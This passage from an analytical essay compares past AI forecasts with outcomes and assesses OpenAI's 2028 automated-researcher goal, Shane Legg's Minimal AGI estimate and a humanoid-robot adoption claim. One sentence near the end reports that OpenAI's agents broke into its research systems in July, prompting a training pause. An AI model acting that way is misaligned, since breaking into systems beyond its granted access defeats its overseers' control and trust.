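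| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

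These forecasters were more bullish than almost anyone, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure was months out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so with the correct figure, someone who expected it to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Assuming steady growth, the companies passed the $16 billion forecast for December around the start of August, a slip ratio of about 0.6.

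In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a larger, mostly different group the same questions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares both sets of answers with events up to 2023. The table updates some of these comparisons.

| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
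| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | not yet |
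| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | not yet |

When Alexander graded the 2016 group, six milestones had come earlier than its median forecast and six later. The 2022 group did much worse, with nine milestones early and none late. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT reached five more within three months, although the researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

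Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current year. The median date moved back three years in the six years between the two surveys, or half a year per year, compared with 0.8 years per year in Moore's surveys of speech researchers. The researchers were also poor at predicting the order of the milestones. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

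The survey groups' biggest mistake was about mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student got 90. That took nine years, and the 2016 group had allowed 35, a ratio of 0.26. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The survey had asked for something much easier, yet the 2016 group's date was 40 years too late (a ratio of 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2) and the 2022 group's was 11 years too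 late.

Laundry, by contrast, is taking longer than forecast. The 2016 group expected it to take five and a half years, and more than ten have passed, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 1.8. The forecasts on Alexander's list therefore fared very differently for work a computer can check than for work with physical objects. A program can attempt millions of proofs and learn at once which are correct, but it has no comparable way to practice turning sleeves right side out.

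Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 one forecaster guessed that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A new model soon reached about 12 hours, and the forecaster retracted the guess in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By late November the best public models had reached about 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so the original guess was close.

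### A date OpenAI says it met

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its intern goal. If so, the goal took about ten months, as forecast, and the slip ratio is 1. Like ARPA's speech programme, it would be a rare case of a dated AI goal met on time.

ARPA's study group fixed the vocabulary, error rate and computing power before any team started work. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes OpenAI's announced goal as "an intern-level research assistant". When OpenAI declared success, it defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also measured the result itself.

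OpenAI published figures specific enough to debate. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In a November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight. But the company had promised only an intern, and interns need help too. Its researchers clearly value the agents. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

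It seems fairest to say that OpenAI kept a loosely worded promise. If it had published a threshold in October 2025, such as a success rate on tasks of a stated length, outsiders could have checked whether it was met.

### Eight questions for a dated claim

The old misses suggest what to ask when somebody announces a new date:

- Which event has the date? A demonstration can come decades before wide use.
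- Who decides whether it has happened? Kurzweil gave himself credit for a forecast about dictated text that he admitted had not come true.
- Which conditions do the builders hold fixed, and will they still hold for customers?
- How reliable does the machine have to be? One that works alone needs far fewer errors than one whose work a person checks.
- Does the event require new hardware in the world? Factories build robots much more slowly than companies copy software.
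- Which input is scarce? Money can buy computing power and often data, but it can't reliably buy an idea that nobody has had.
- What does the forecaster gain from an early date, or from a late one?
- How have earlier dates for the same event moved? If a date keeps receding as fast as time passes, it carries very little information.

### OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028

The event OpenAI has forecast is not well defined. Harvey described an AI that handles entire research projects on its own, while *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that also sets its own research questions. OpenAI's September post described a researcher that works "under human supervision". Choosing good questions is much harder than answering somebody else's, so OpenAI, which would again judge its own success, could meet the date under one definition and miss it under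 another.

The conditions are favourable because the customer is OpenAI itself, which can arrange its computers and code to suit the agents and have people check their work. OpenAI also needs no new hardware apart from data centres, which it is building anyway.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle. Errors have time to build up in a project that lasts months. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that OpenAI's staff find that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial correction.

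The growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete is the best argument for the date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

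March 2028 is 16 months after that measurement. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about 22-fold by then, to nearly 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach about 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks. A 15-week horizon would be long enough for a respectable research project, if a 50% success rate is acceptable.

METR's measurements are rough. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for one model had an error range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

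OpenAI's own tasks are messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside the companies to estimate the task length at which AI's success rate falls to 80%. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, a thirtieth or less of what METR-style extrapolations imply. Getting from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes just over seven doublings, which would take until about the end of 2028 even at METR's fastest rate, and until early 2031 at seven months a doubling. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations.

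Requiring an 80% success rate may be too strict for a supervised researcher, though, since people can throw away failed attempts. OpenAI's unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so the odds of success grew 3.6 times in seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, the success rate in March 2028 would be about 92%. An AI that reliable would be an impressive assistant for a day's work, but this wouldn't be evidence that it could run a project for three months.

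A separate dispute is whether AI is already speeding up AI research, which would bring the date closer. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for this year was also too slow. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, as Mowshowitz recalled in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

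METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. OpenAI published more evidence and found less acceleration. Its index of model ability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the industry on a different mix of tests.

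Experimental results are also mixed. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model. That task had a clear score, and models did worse on tasks without one. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

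The scarce inputs are probably research judgement and the computing power to run experiments. Research judgement is hard to train into models because companies train them by rewarding success, and it can take months to tell whether a research direction was a good one.

Announcing an early date helps OpenAI raise money and recruit. But Kahn reported that Pachocki has called for a slowdown, which is an unusual way to sell a product, even if warning about its power also advertises it. A slowdown would also delay the automated researcher. Companies in the 1980s did not have to stop work because their robots were too capable, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into its research systems in July. Later restrictions cut the computing power for experiments with its strongest class of model by a further 59% in a week.

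The March 2028 date has not moved since October 2025, and OpenAI says it met its previous goal. By that date, a supervised agent that carries out substantial projects with checkable results seems more likely than not, and one that decides what is worth studying less likely than not.

### Shane Legg's 65%

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

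AGI is an ability, so it could arrive without anyone buying anything or building new machines. Legg has suggested a test in which a team spends a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task that the system fails. This test is better than most definitions of AGI, but no independent body has agreed to run it, and the result would depend on how hard the team looked.

The system needs to be only as reliable as a typical person, who makes plenty of mistakes. The conditions are much harder, because Legg's definition does not limit them and one stubborn weakness could count against the system. Researchers in both of Grace's surveys expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first milestones reached, but Alexander found in 2023 that machines still could not beat the best players.

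Today's models are far better than a typical person at mathematics and worse at some ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard expected of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An Epoch employee is probably more skilled than the typical person Legg has in mind, so this is weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears. Progress is limited by the remaining gaps, such as models' inability to learn a job over weeks as a new employee does. More training may close these gaps, or companies may need a new idea.

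Google DeepMind benefits when people expect AGI soon. But in 2011 Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2028, and his date has hardly moved in the 15 years since, while the dates in other surveys kept getting later. This consistency is the best evidence for the forecast, but it is not conclusive, because "minimal" AGI may be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

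A probability can't simply be right or wrong, but it can be scored. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Legg's 65% forecast would score 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it does not, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. Legg's forecast implies a 35% chance of a miss, so a miss would be weak evidence that the forecast was unreasonable. A somewhat lower figure, perhaps 40%, fits the evidence from office work better, but nobody has a good way to calculate it.

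### A humanoid in one American home in ten

The third claim, which Brooks quoted from the head of a humanoid robot company, is that humanoid robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. It is the easiest to judge, because anyone can compare sales with the number of households. The only ambiguity is the word "humanoid", which companies may stretch to cover robots on wheels.

The event would require about 13 million robots, which is close to wide use. If makers doubled their 2025 shipments of about 13,000 every year, they would ship about 820,000 in total from 2025 to 2030. To reach 13 million by 2030, shipments would have to grow about 3.75-fold every year for five years, even if every robot went to an American home and none broke down. At the $20,000 price of 1X's Neo, buyers would spend $260 billion.

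The robot's makers also can't standardize the conditions, because every kitchen is different and some have toddlers in them. The robot has to be reliable enough to work near toddlers without supervision, because remote operators would be expensive for 13 million homes. Data on handling objects is still scarce.

The forecaster sells humanoid robots and needs investors. Earlier dates for home robots have also kept slipping, from South Korea's plan for 2013 to the home tests 1X promised for 2025.

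The robots' software may well improve more than people expect. Google DeepMind's results on car production lines in November 2026 were better than many sceptics expected, and progress in language models helps robots plan. But a breakthrough in 2028 would leave two years to build the factories and persuade 13 million families. The chance of meeting the date is probably below 1%.

### Multiplying the dates

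These dates come from applying slip ratios of 1.5 and 3 to the time each forecaster allowed. The humanoid claim is treated as a forecast made at the end of 2025 for the end of 2030.

| Claim | Time allowed | Date announced | At a ratio of 1.5 | At a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | 29 months | March 2028 | mid-2029 | early 2033 |
| Legg: Minimal AGI | 13 months | end of 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
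| Humanoids in 10% of American homes | 5 years | end of 2030 | mid-2033 | end of 2040 |

The method is poor, though its results are not absurd. At a ratio of 3, it puts Minimal AGI three years before OpenAI's automated researcher, only because Legg spoke a year later. The correction also shrinks as the announced date approaches, so a forecast of AGI tomorrow would be extended by only a day or two. Counting instead from 2011, when Legg's date was 17 years away, moves Minimal AGI to between 2036 and 2062.

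The choice of ratios is just as arbitrary. Recent ratios from mathematics and revenue range from 0.2 to 0.6. Applied to OpenAI's researcher, they give dates between April 2026, which has passed without one, and spring 2027. The older cases give 2033. The date therefore depends on which cases we pick, and the calculation provides no information about OpenAI itself.

Multiplying an announced timeline by a past ratio is most useful when the new claim faces the same obstacles as the old ones. The humanoid claim does, and even a ratio of 3 may be too low for it. OpenAI's claim shares fewer of those obstacles, and the company publishes success rates for tasks of different lengths. If the rate for day-long tasks is still near 35% in the middle of 2027, OpenAI will be very unlikely to meet its March 2028 date, regardless of the precedent from dictation.
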